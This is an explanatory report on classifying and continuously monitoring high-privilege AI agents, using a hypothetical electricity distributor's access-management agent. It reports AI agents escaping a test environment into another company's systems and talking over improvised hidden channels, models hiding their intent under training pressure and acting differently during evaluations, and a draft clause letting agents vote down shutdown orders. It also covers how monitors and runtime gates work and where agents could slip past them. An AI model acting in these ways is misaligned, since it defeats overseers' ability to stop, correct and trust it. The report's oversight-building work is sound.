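# Continuous monitoring and board notification for high-privilege AI agents in critical systems

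## Which AI agents need the strictest oversight?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human involvement in each step. A chatbot asked about a late invoice writes an answer, whereas an agent can open the accounts system, find the invoice and pay it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that tools for taking action, such as changing a file, running a program or moving money, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026.

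High-privilege AI agents in critical systems are the main candidates for the highest tier, the class of agents to which an organisation applies its strictest controls. How much harm an agent can do depends largely on its privileges, which are the rights that an organisation's computer systems grant to an account, such as the right to read a database or approve a payment. A high-privilege agent has permission to change or disable important systems, data, money or other accounts' access. A critical system, such as a bank's payment system or the controls of an electricity network, is one whose failure or misuse would seriously harm people, essential services or the organisation's survival.

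*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider lacks permission to delete the logs, but the agent has it and deletes them, a pattern security engineers call a "confused deputy".

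An agent's privilege is different from its autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps towards a goal). An agent with wide permissions can follow a fixed script, and an agent that can only read files can still decide for itself how to use them.

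### Monitoring, escalation and the board

Continuous monitoring is automated observation of an agent while it runs, and it can raise an alarm or pause the agent before the task ends. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 with authors from universities, companies and civil society groups, covers a very similar idea called "real-time failure detection". Monitoring relies on signals, which are recorded facts about an agent's behaviour that can indicate trouble, such as a request for a file that the task does not need. One source of signals is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, and checking this text is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Harmless behaviour sometimes triggers an alert too, which is called a false alarm.

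An alarm is of little use unless someone is responsible for responding to it. An escalation path is the fixed order in which a problem passes to people with more authority, with a time limit at each step. Someone on the path, preferably near its start, has stop authority, the power to pause or shut down an agent without further permission. If that person acts in time, the result may be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

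Most people on an escalation path belong to management. Executives and their staff choose the agents, set their permissions, pay for the monitoring and respond to alarms. The board's directors supervise management. They decide how much risk the company will accept, make sure the executives have built working controls, and question them when something goes wrong, but they do not watch dashboards themselves. Board notification means telling directors about a specific event outside the regular reporting cycle. Directors can also ask for independent assurance, which is checking by people who neither run the agent nor report to those who do.

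IMDA offers an example of how to divide responsibility for agents. Product teams design, test and monitor them. Cybersecurity teams set baseline safeguards and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report faults. "Key decision makers" set the goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation process. This group includes board members, chief executives and department heads, so the framework does not specify what a director should do that an executive should not. That distinction matters for a highest-tier agent because the executives who approved it have reasons to keep believing in it.

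### An agent at an electricity distributor

A hypothetical company distributes electricity over local lines to a region's homes, hospitals and waterworks. Its control room uses an AI agent with two powers.

The agent can change access rights. It opens accounts for contractors, adds and removes staff permissions on the control-room systems, and closes the accounts of people who leave.

The agent can also propose switching operations, the sequences of opening and closing circuit breakers that isolate a line for repair or route power around a fault. A control engineer reads each proposal and carries it out or rejects it. The agent has no permission to send commands to the breakers. It reads network measurements, outage reports and staff records, and keeps notes from one session to the next.

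### Why approval before launch is not enough

Testing software before release and then leaving it running until the next version works tolerably well for programs that take the same steps whenever they get the same input, but less well for AI agents, which choose their steps. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the same instructions can lead an agent to different actions because the underlying model is partly random and the information in front of it changes. For this reason, IMDA recommends running pre-launch tests repeatedly and on varied data, but treats them only as a baseline. Some failures, especially those that arise when several agents work together, may show up only over time and under real conditions.

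Tests may also overstate how well an agent behaves. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which makes a clean result before launch weaker evidence.

Permissions can also become outdated. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do. The initial review may have been sound for the system as it was at the time. A related weakness arises when permissions are checked only once, as the agent starts up, because an attacker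 can exploit the old "allow" decision long after the reason for it has gone.

The same thing could happen at the distributor without an attacker. Suppose the company approves its agent in March, the supplier replaces the underlying model in May, and somebody connects a contractor's scheduling tool in June. By July, the control room is running a system that nobody has assessed. IMDA wants organisations to name in advance the events that reopen a review, including model updates, modified tools and changes in the business setting.

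Some people argue that organisations should confine agents by design, with isolated environments and hard limits on what they can do, instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints assume "you can predict failures", and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. The reply is sound, but hard limits are still more dependable, because they work even when nobody is watching the alarms. IMDA seems right to start with limits that the computer system itself enforces, rather than instructions to the agent, and then add extra monitoring and human review wherever the limits are less dependable. Approval before launch is still the natural time to set those limits.

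No organisation can monitor every agent equally closely, because logging every step is expensive and people have to read the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk, and they want companies to sort agents by risk first. They cite the AI developer Anthropic, which cut the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier check only on what that flagged.

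### Stakes, reversibility and what the design allows

Partnership on AI names three factors that determine how robust failure detection needs to be.

**Stakes** are how serious the consequences would be if the agent failed. The organisation's high-stakes examples include access to sensitive personal or financial data, work that affects health or safety, and the ability to alter critical code or system operations. Scheduling meetings and summarising documents are low-stakes. The setting matters as much as the action. Editing a marketing department's timetable is trivial, but editing one that repair crews use to check which power lines are dead is dangerous. Both of the distributor agent's powers are high-stakes because a bad switching plan can cut off power to a hospital and a bad access change can give the wrong person access to the control room.

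**Reversibility** is how easily someone can correct or undo an action. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deletion of data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Many actions fall in between, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give a stricter test. Exact restoration has three requirements:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
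- whoever is to restore it already has the power to do so without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

Changing access rights can do lasting harm, even though an administrator can reverse a setting more easily than a payment. A log of the old permissions meets the record requirement, but the change can still fall short of the other two. An agent that manages access can remove the rights of the administrator who would have to repair the damage. If a contractor's account had wide access for an hour, then even after the account is closed, the contractor still knows any network plans they read. Restoring the old permissions exactly can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring a saved copy wiped out edits that someone else had made after the agent's mistake. In the same way, restoring last night's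 access list would cancel every legitimate change made since.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0, which covers calls that only read, to R4, which covers disclosure to outsiders and anything the classifier does not recognise. Of the 536 tools they classified, 115, about a fifth, were in R4. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, working largely from AI-proposed ratings, only 75 of 148 judgements matched the draft list, and 67 were more severe. Neither set of ratings is definitive. A company should therefore expect its own staff to disagree about which actions are reversible, and it is safer to resolve those disagreements before an incident.

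Partnership on AI uses **affordances** to mean what an agent's design enables it to do. An agent that uses a few predefined tools and keeps its memory only for a single episode has few affordances. One that selects and combines tools for itself, remembers across sessions and plans far ahead has many, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade. The distributor's agent keeps notes, so one false entry saying that a contractor has passed a security check could affect decisions for months. Its ability to combine tools is more worrying, because although it cannot operate a breaker itself, it can create an account with permission to do so.

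*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) covers similar topics under more headings, including whether an agent supervises other agents and whether its actions run in chained or continuous workflows.

Partnership on AI's published tables are illustrative and contain no formula for combining the three factors. An average would be misleading, because a dangerous permission is no less dangerous when an agent also has a hundred harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool call by its most serious applicable effect, and it makes sense to assign a whole agent's tier the same way, by its most dangerous permission.

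### How existing schemes sort agents

The simplest scales measure only autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, with four degrees: the system only recommends, acts once a human approves, acts unless a human steps in, or acts with no human involved. The distributor's agent fits no single degree, because it only makes recommendations about switching but acts by itself on access rights. This kind of scale works well for describing a single permission but poorly for describing a whole agent, and it does not measure what is at stake.

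Aylward (2026) proposes a fuller scheme in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, a January 2026 Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents in the standards process of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Aylward assigns tiers by potential for harm, financial impact, data sensitivity, autonomy, ability to self-modify and irreversibility of actions.

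| Tier | Examples | Protection of the control software | Approval of actions | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, minimal | Chatbots, filters | Software attestation | Audit only | Every 24 hours |
| T1, low | Coding assistants, content creation | Software attestation and audit | Asynchronous, 5 seconds | Every hour |
| T2, medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified hardware or a protected processor area | Asynchronous, 1 second | Every 5 minutes |
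| T3, high | Critical infrastructure, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Several protected processor areas and a hardware security module | Synchronous, 100 milliseconds | Continuous |
| T4, restricted | Weaponised systems, export-controlled AGI | Physical isolation and control by several parties | Human in the loop | Real time |

Critical infrastructure falls in T3, which requires continuous check-in. At each check-in, the agent provides an attestation, a cryptographic proof that its software is in its certified state, and a supervising authority issues a short-lived token in return. The check-in does not assess what the agent is doing, so an agent with intact software could pass every one while locking the distributor's engineers out of their control room. "Approval" in T3 normally comes from an automated policy engine, because no person could read and judge a request in a tenth of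 a second, though the engine may refer high-risk requests to people.

One clause is hard to reconcile with stop authority because it gives agents a veto over the people who are supposed to be able to stop them. If a fleet of T3 or T4 agents receives a valid shutdown order that its internal policy marks as anomalous, the agents may vote, and a majority of more than about 75% can reject the order. They then enter a restricted mode and alert a human review board. Aylward intends this as a defence against a hijacked authority that orders, for example, a hospital to shut down.

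Aylward's draft is not an accepted standard. Its IETF status page lists one individual author, no assigned publication stream and an expiry date of 30 July 2026, and Aylward describes the tier table as illustrative and tunable. The draft is useful as a worked example of checks that become stricter as the consequences grow, but a company that cited it as an accepted benchmark would overstate its authority.

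Singapore took a different route. Its minister for digital development announced the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's own statement. A revised version followed on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It has no fixed tiers. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and lists what drives each:

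- Impact depends on how much error the setting tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data and external systems, whether it can write as well as read, and how reversible its changes are.
- Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to untrusted outside systems, reliance on an external supplier, and the complexity of the whole system. The May version added the last two.

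This method adds likelihood to Partnership on AI's criteria of stakes and reversibility. Likelihood is harder to estimate than impact for an agent that has never run before, so for a critical system it would be unwise to let an optimistic guess about likelihood offset a severe impact.

Companies that contributed case studies to the framework did build tiers. Dayos, an enterprise automation firm, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility, and whether a human could realistically review every step. An agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30%, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments, security changes and permission modifications.

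Yet Dayos's fully automated group includes "access requests", and the case study does not explain how granting an access request differs from modifying a permission. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated cases every two weeks, on the reasoning that errors there are reversible. That interval is fine for access to a shared calendar, but two weeks is a long time for the wrong person to hold a control room login.

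Other schemes also rank control of infrastructure near the top. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) places it in a "critical" tier that requires formal safety analysis, independent attack testing and, where the law provides for it, a regulator's prior approval.

### How one permission changes the tier

The distributor's agent belongs in the highest tier, and its power over access rights is what puts it there. Different sets of permissions give different results:

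| What the agent may do | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change access rights and propose switching | Highest | It can give an account control of the breakers or shut out the people who would stop it |
| Propose switching only | Middle | An engineer stands between a bad plan and the network |
| Change access rights only | Highest | The main danger is untouched |
| Propose switching and carry it out | Highest | Errors reach the network directly, and a blackout has no undo |

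Removing the access permission lowers the tier, but removing switching does not, even though switching sounds more dangerous. Losing the access permission reduces the model's authority without changing its capability.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built on this distinction at the oil company ExxonMobil. Each agent gets one rating for what it can do and another for what it may do, both on five-level scales, and the permission rating cannot exceed the capability rating. One deployed system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run unsupervised, but the company requires supervision because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, although it could do more. Nobody can reverse a wrong equipment choice once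 the equipment is down the well, but a reviewer can still catch a wrong recommendation. The distributor's agent would be in much the same position without its access permission. Both cases come from one company, and the paper does not compare error rates at different permission levels, so they show that the method is workable but not that it prevents accidents.

The middle tier also depends on the engineer actually reading the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) places a deployment at the relevant level only when the approval log shows that human approvals are substantive; a setting that requires approval is not enough. If the distributor's engineers approve every plan within seconds, the agent is in effect operating the network and belongs back in the highest tier.

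Not every scheme would give the distributor lighter oversight for removing the permission. Aylward's table lists critical infrastructure as a T3 example without distinguishing agents that advise from agents that act, although his criteria include autonomy and irreversibility. A company that classifies agents by sector will monitor too many of them at full intensity. If it classifies them by permissions instead, it has to keep an accurate list of those permissions, which is difficult when agents can acquire rights through other accounts.

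### Should anyone run such an agent yet?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advised in May 2026 that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They argue that security tools for agents are immature, controls designed for people do not always work for agents, and current evaluations only partly capture real conditions. If every organisation followed this advice, no agent would be in the highest tier. The advice would probably rule out even the distributor's advice-only agent, because switching a power network is a sensitive task.

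The same document opens by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. Much of its detailed advice, such as having several agents and a human agree before high-stakes actions, would also be excessive for low-risk work. Its monitoring recommendations are similarly demanding. The agencies seem to be writing both for organisations that will heed the warning and for those that have already acted against it.

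Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a more permissive line. Its statement of 24 July responded to a test in which OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agency repeated its warnings but judged that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defence. It set conditions for their use: minimal permissions, human approval of high-impact actions, continuous monitoring, regular attack testing and isolation. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and widen an agent's autonomy and privileges as assurance matures. Cyber defence agents would need high privileges fairly early in that process, because containing an intrusion often means disconnecting machines or suspending accounts.

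The two positions are compatible if "only low-risk tasks" describes where to start. The May guidance supports that reading, since its conclusion recommends deploying agents incrementally, beginning with low-risk tasks. The disagreement is then about when to move beyond those tasks, and neither document gives a test for whether assurance has matured enough for a company to do so.

Published examples tend to be cautious. Dayos does not let its agent change permissions. According to IMDA, Singapore's government technology agency excluded critical infrastructure from the first phase of its coding agent rollout. ExxonMobil's field agent only gives advice. But firms that volunteer case studies are probably more careful than most, and Srikumar and Nguyen describe companies from banking to healthcare putting agents into critical functions without the monitoring that regulators assume is in place.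 None of these sources gives an accident rate for high-privilege agents, with or without strict controls, so deciding whether to wait or proceed means weighing plausible accounts of failure against expected benefits.

An organisation that sides with the Five Eyes agencies still needs to define a highest tier so that it can recognise and refuse such agents. The distributor can follow the agencies' advice without much difficulty. Its staff can keep managing contractors' accounts by hand, though this involves some tedious work, and the agent can keep proposing switching plans for an engineer to check. If the company also automates access rights, it is choosing to run a highest-tier agent against the agencies' advice, and its directors should know that before the agent is switched on.

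## What should be monitored, and what counts as a warning sign?

If the electricity distributor lets its agent change access rights, it needs to notice quickly when the agent does something wrong. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommends monitoring everything an agent does, including its inputs, outputs and internal processes. The list covers user prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions, actions, and changes of identity and privilege.

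The agencies suggest two ways to turn these records into alarms. A rule triggers an alarm whenever a specific event occurs, such as an attempt to delete a log. A behavioural baseline describes what the agent usually does and triggers an alarm when its activity differs enough from that. Rules are easier to explain and test, but someone has to anticipate each event. Baselines can catch unanticipated behaviour, but they also flag harmless changes, and a new agent has no history to compare with.

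The guidance contains no numerical thresholds and does not rank the signals, so each company has to work out what is normal for its own agents. For the distributor, the list might translate into this:

| Signal | What to record | Normal | Alarm | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and privilege changes | Each account, key and permission that the agent creates, changes or uses, and the reason | A contractor's account with a work order and an end date | The agent changes its own rights or uses a key from an unknown source | Hijacked account, impersonation, rights that have grown unnoticed |
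| Tool calls and results | Tool, inputs, output, time, and any refusal | Staff records, outage reports and the access system, in familiar orders | An unknown tool, or a second route to something the system has just refused | Compromised tool, or an agent working around a limit |
| Network traffic and resource use | Destinations, data volumes, computing time, number of model calls | A short list of internal servers | An outside address, a burst of data, a loop of repeated calls | Data theft, escape from isolation, runaway planning |
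| Memory and retrieved content | What the agent read or wrote, with source and version | Current network diagrams and its own notes | An old diagram, a note with no source, instructions hidden in a document | Poisoned memory, manipulation, outdated information |
| Reasoning text | What the model writes before each action | A plan that follows the work order | Text about avoiding a check or concealing a step | Deliberate evasion, or a misunderstanding before it does harm |
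| Departures from the approved goal | The current objective and the pattern of work | Isolating a line, closing expired accounts | A changed objective, or the same objective with very different actions | Goal drift, harmful shortcuts |
| Gaps between words and actions | The agent's report and a separate system record | The agent reports closing 12 accounts, and 12 have closed | The two disagree | False reports, hidden actions, broken tools |
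| Patterns across many agents | Messages, delegated tasks, shared files | Two agents exchange outage data through an approved queue | Unrelated agents start reading each other's files | Unplanned coordination, a compromise that spreads |

### Identity, tools and network traffic

Identity signals are hard to interpret for this agent because its job is to change permissions, and an alert on every change would go off all day. The monitor has to compare each change with a reason recorded elsewhere, such as a work order in a system the agent cannot edit. An account that has no matching order, or that still exists after its order has expired, is worth investigating.

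The Five Eyes agencies also want organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key not listed in it. This stops an unknown agent but not an attacker who has stolen a registered agent's keys. The agencies warn that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss such an impostor until it does something clearly abnormal.

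The origin of a credential is another clue. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a rule that refuses a credential if the company did not issue it, or if the agent found it in a shared workspace, a public dataset or a paste site, or got it from another agent. An agent that stumbles on an administrator's password in a shared folder has a working key, but nobody has decided that it should have one. Identity signals have already proved useful: the alert that preceded OpenAI's discovery that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face concerned "unusual identity-related API call activity", according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

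The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording the results of tool calls as well as the calls themselves, in a form people can read. A tool may do much of its work outside the monitor's coverage, so the call alone may not show what happened. For example, "run maintenance script" might restart one server or wipe ten. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a longer list of events worth logging, including prompt assembly, permission checks, new skill installations, credential access, memory updates and outgoing messages. Refused calls also belong in the log. One refused call is usually a mistake, but if the agent then tries three other routes to the same file, the record helps operators see where its plan conflicts with its permissions.

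Network and resource signals are cruder, but monitoring them does not require understanding the agent. A connection to an unfamiliar address is visible whatever the agent's reason for making it. The agencies describe a scenario in which a small coordination fault makes several agents replan and hand tasks back and forth, increasing tool calls and message traffic until they strain the system. They treat degraded or unusual performance as a possible sign of compromise, and recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

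Raghav and colleagues set a rule for persistent agents. An agent must wait for human approval if it has failed at a task more than 12 times in a row, used more than two million tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and probed outside its permitted scope at least once. Requiring all three keeps the rule from interrupting an agent that is merely stuck. However, an agent that probes outside its scope on the first attempt does not trigger the rule, so a company would need a separate alarm for that.

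### Memory and retrieved content

Agents act on what they read, and a log of actions alone cannot explain why a sensible-looking agent did something foolish. Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, sets out the minimum evidence for each retrieval of a document:

- the query;
- the identity of the user or agent;
- the decision on whether that identity may see the material;
- the identifier and version of each source;
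- a code giving the reason for allowing, refusing or redacting it.

*AGL-1* is a proposal by an independent researcher, and Sure reports no test of it, but the version number is a useful item to monitor. If the distributor rebuilt a substation in April and its agent proposes a switching plan from the March diagram, the plan may be correct for the old network but not for the current one. A monitor that compares version numbers can catch the mismatch before an engineer has to.

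Notes that the agent writes to itself also need a source and an expiry date. Otherwise nobody can find the decisions that relied on a false entry or be sure that the entry has been removed.

### Reasoning text

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the agent's reasoning text, usually alongside the proposed action, and looks for warning signs such as a plan to get around a test or mislead a user. It then produces a flag or a score, which can trigger an alert or hold the action. The reasoning text may reveal that the agent has misread a work order or intends to skip a check before the agent changes anything in the access system.

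OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be "far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), this works only if the text is readable, it is faithful to the reasoning that drives the model's behaviour, and the monitor can use it to detect harm.

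*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how much a monitor misses if it reads only a model's final answer. The experiments gave open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) questions with misleading hints. When a model's reasoning text acknowledged that the hint had influenced it, a monitor reading only the answer would have missed this in 55.4% of cases. The paper recommends treating any divergence between the reasoning and the answer as a warning sign in itself. In 11.8% of cases the influence appeared in neither text. Detecting it might require measuring the model's internal activity, which a company that rents its model from a supplier normally cannot do.

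Training can also ruin this signal. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising "bad thoughts" during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. The distributor did not train its agent and cannot check for this, so it should ask the supplier whether the reasoning text was rewarded or penalised during training, and ask again whenever the supplier replaces the model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) argues that oversight schemes should not rely on chain-of-thought monitoring until someone has measured its limits under real operating conditions.

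### Goals, reports and groups of agents

The Five Eyes agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objective with an approved specification before the agent acts. This check detects a changed objective, but not a harmful way of pursuing the original one. In an example from the same guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts, and it would pass the check because its stated objective still matches the specification.

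A monitor therefore needs a record of how the agent normally pursues each goal. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework from researchers at Barclays and Columbia University, keeps a separate baseline for each goal. It records how often different events occur and different tools are used, then measures how far recent behaviour has moved from the baseline. One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they have nothing in common.

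Suppose that when the distributor's agent closes expired accounts, 70% of its calls normally go to staff records and 30% to the access system. This week, 30% go to staff records, 40% to the access system, and 30% to a contractor messaging tool. The divergence is about 0.21. Whether that should trigger an alarm depends on how much the figure varies in ordinary weeks, so MI9 adjusts its thresholds to past variation. If the agent announces a new goal, MI9 accepts a new baseline only when the behaviour fits the announcement.

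MI9 sorts what it records into cognitive events (such as setting a goal or reading memory), action events (such as calling a tool), and coordination events (such as messaging another agent). Some agent frameworks let a company see all three kinds, but a thin connection to a supplier's model mainly exposes actions. A distributor that bought such a connection would have no goal or memory events to compare.

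The evidence for MI9 comes from 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. MI9 detected nearly all of the planted violations but blocked only 58% of the attempts while they were in progress. The MI9 paper acknowledges that it still needs validation in live systems.

Comparing what an agent says with what it does is simpler in principle. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want monitors to flag discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviour, and to check agents' reports against system logs. This requires a record that did not come from the agent. If the distributor's agent reports closing 12 accounts, operators can check the number in the access system. A mismatch does not prove deception, since a tool may have returned "success" after failing or the agent may have miscounted. The control room still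 needs to know about it, because staff may believe that access has been removed when it has not.

Some failures don't show up in any single agent's record. The agencies recommend unified audit logs for all interactions between agents, and warn that one compromised agent can spread false information to others through trusted or hidden channels. A hidden channel can be as ordinary as a message board. In June 2026, responders at OpenAI traced an alert to agents that were using an improvised one to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

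### How a runtime check works

Signals become much more useful when a monitor can act on them before the agent's action takes effect. A runtime check is a gate between the agent and its tools. Suppose the distributor's agent wants to give a contractor's account access to the network diagrams:

1. The agent sends its request, and the gate holds it before it reaches the access system.
2. The gate puts the request into a standard form. Raghav and colleagues use four fields: the principal (the person, agent or program asking), the action, the resource, and the context, such as the time or the work order.
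3. The gate finds the policies that apply and looks up the relevant history, for example whether an engineer has already approved this change.
4. It allows the request, blocks it, pauses the agent, or refers the request to a person.
5. It records the request, the decision and the version of the policy, and updates the history for the next check.

In Raghav and colleagues' design, several policies can apply at once. Among policies of equal priority, the strictest takes precedence, so a refusal overrides a requirement for approval, which overrides permission. If no policy applies, the gate blocks the action. Under one of their sample policies, a safety agent at a liquefied natural gas terminal may stop a transfer by itself when a validated sensor reports a leak, but it needs the control-room supervisor's approval to restart the transfer. This makes sense for gas, but the distributor could not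 simply let its agent close accounts freely and open them only with approval, because closing the wrong account can lock out an engineer during a blackout.

Some companies can check an agent's actions only afterwards, for example because their supplier provides logs but no way to intercept those actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that such a check can detect and report violations but cannot prevent them. For the distributor's agent, that is a serious drawback and a reason to choose a different supplier. The paper also distinguishes a gate that the agent is supposed to consult, which it can skip, from one that it has to pass through.

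The gate can fail. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the default should then be to block everything, at least where a regulator requires the control, although this means the agent stops working whenever the gate fails. The distributor can accept this as long as its staff can still change access rights by hand.

### When each step is allowed and the sequence is not

Ordinary access control checks whether an account may perform a given type of action, without considering what the account did just before. After the Hugging Face breach, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending an outbound request each look ordinary, and that they amount to a breach only as a sequence.

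Kaptein and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. They call the sequence of steps that an agent has taken so far its path, and define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path so far, and s is the action it now proposes. Σ is shared information about all the organisation's agents, such as who has opened which kinds of data. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, always giving the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce a decision.

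Access control is the special case where the policy uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1. Written instructions to the agent make some paths less likely, but they are not a policy in this sense because they do not evaluate or stop anything.

With several policies in force, the system combines their results p₁, p₂ and so on into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

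The distributor's agent is allowed to read network diagrams to plan switching, and to post notes in a contractor's scheduling tool so that crews know when to arrive. If it opens a diagram of the hospital's power supply, which the company rates 4 out of 5 for sensitivity, and then proposes a note to the contractor, two of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies apply.

The first guards against leaks. If the proposed action sends data outside the company, it returns the highest sensitivity that the agent has touched, divided by the maximum. Here that is 4/5, or 0.8. The second limits the length of a task, and its score rises steadily with the number of steps. The agent has taken 10 steps out of an allowed 100, so this policy returns 0.1. Together they give:

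v = 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82

If the company blocks anything above 0.7, the note does not go out. If the same agent had proposed the same note with the same tool at the same point, but had not opened anything sensitive, the first policy would have returned 0. The combined score would then have been 0.1, and the note would have gone through.

The example also shows the method's weakness, which is that the leak policy doesn't check what the note says. Because the agent had seen the hospital diagram earlier, the policy would block a note saying "the crew arrives at nine" as well as a copy of the diagram. A company can send such cases to an engineer instead of blocking them, but reviewing them takes the engineer's time.

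Other violations depend on the shared information, Σ. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm with a barrier between its advisers, who know about pending deals, and its traders. An advisory agent opens a deal file and then asks a trading agent for help with a task. Together they have crossed the barrier, but each agent has stayed within its own permissions, so a monitor with access to only one of their paths would find no violation.

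The combined score equals the probability of at least one violation only if the individual violations are independent, and they often are not. It also rises with the number of policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this effect and recommend running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done before letting them block anything.

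The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. It describes a commercial product from Kyvvu, a company with which two of the authors are affiliated. The product's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated against actual violations. An agent that can write and run code may be able to bypass the gate, or pack many actions into a single script that the gate treats as one step. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that the agent does not plan around the policies, which they call reasonable for present agents but fragile, especially for an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores.

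MI9 checks sequences in a more limited way that is easier to verify by hand. Each rule is a small state machine, a diagram of stages with fixed conditions for moving between them. When an agent calls for a bank transfer, the rule moves from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the sequence is valid. If not, the rule reports a violation. The transfer has to wait during those 60 seconds, or the alarm can arrive a minute after the money has gone. Wang and colleagues typically limit a rule to fewer than ten events so that people can audit it, and they accept that the system may miss a violation when events arrive late or out of order.

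### A sample rule for unplanned channels between agents

Developers do not always know which parts of a system could let agents communicate. Raghav and colleagues therefore define a channel as any resource that one principal can write to and another can later read from. A shared folder, a temporary cache or a dataset can qualify, even if nobody meant it to carry messages.

Their sample rule applies when an agent or other principal tries to write to a file store, a cache or a dataset. It triggers if all three of these conditions hold:

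- more than five different principals have written to the resource in the past 24 hours;
- one principal has read the resource after another wrote to it;
- the resource's declared purpose is something other than collaboration.

The write then waits for approval from a security officer, and the system logs it.

For example, the distributor might have a cache for weather forecasts. On Monday, five agents store forecasts there and read one another's entries. No write is held, because the rule applies only to more than five agents. That evening, a sixth agent writes to the cache. The paper's formula updates the count after each decision, so it would allow this write too. The next write, by any agent, has to wait. A security officer opens the cache to check whether it contains only forecasts or whether the agents have been using it to exchange messages.

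Each condition removes some false alarms but creates a gap. The count exempts small groups, so two agents could exchange messages through the cache for months without triggering the rule. Agents that share an account count as one writer, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity. The second condition excludes a store in which each agent reads only its own entries, but it prevents the rule from triggering until one agent has read what another wrote. The third exempts legitimate shared workspaces, so an agent could avoid the rule by using one. A busy cache that many programs share by design would trigger the rule constantly until somebody changed the declared purpose, after which the rule would no longer cover that cache.

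The threshold of five is illustrative, and Raghav and colleagues offer no data for it. A company could first test the rule on a few weeks of old logs to see how many of its ordinary shared resources qualify.

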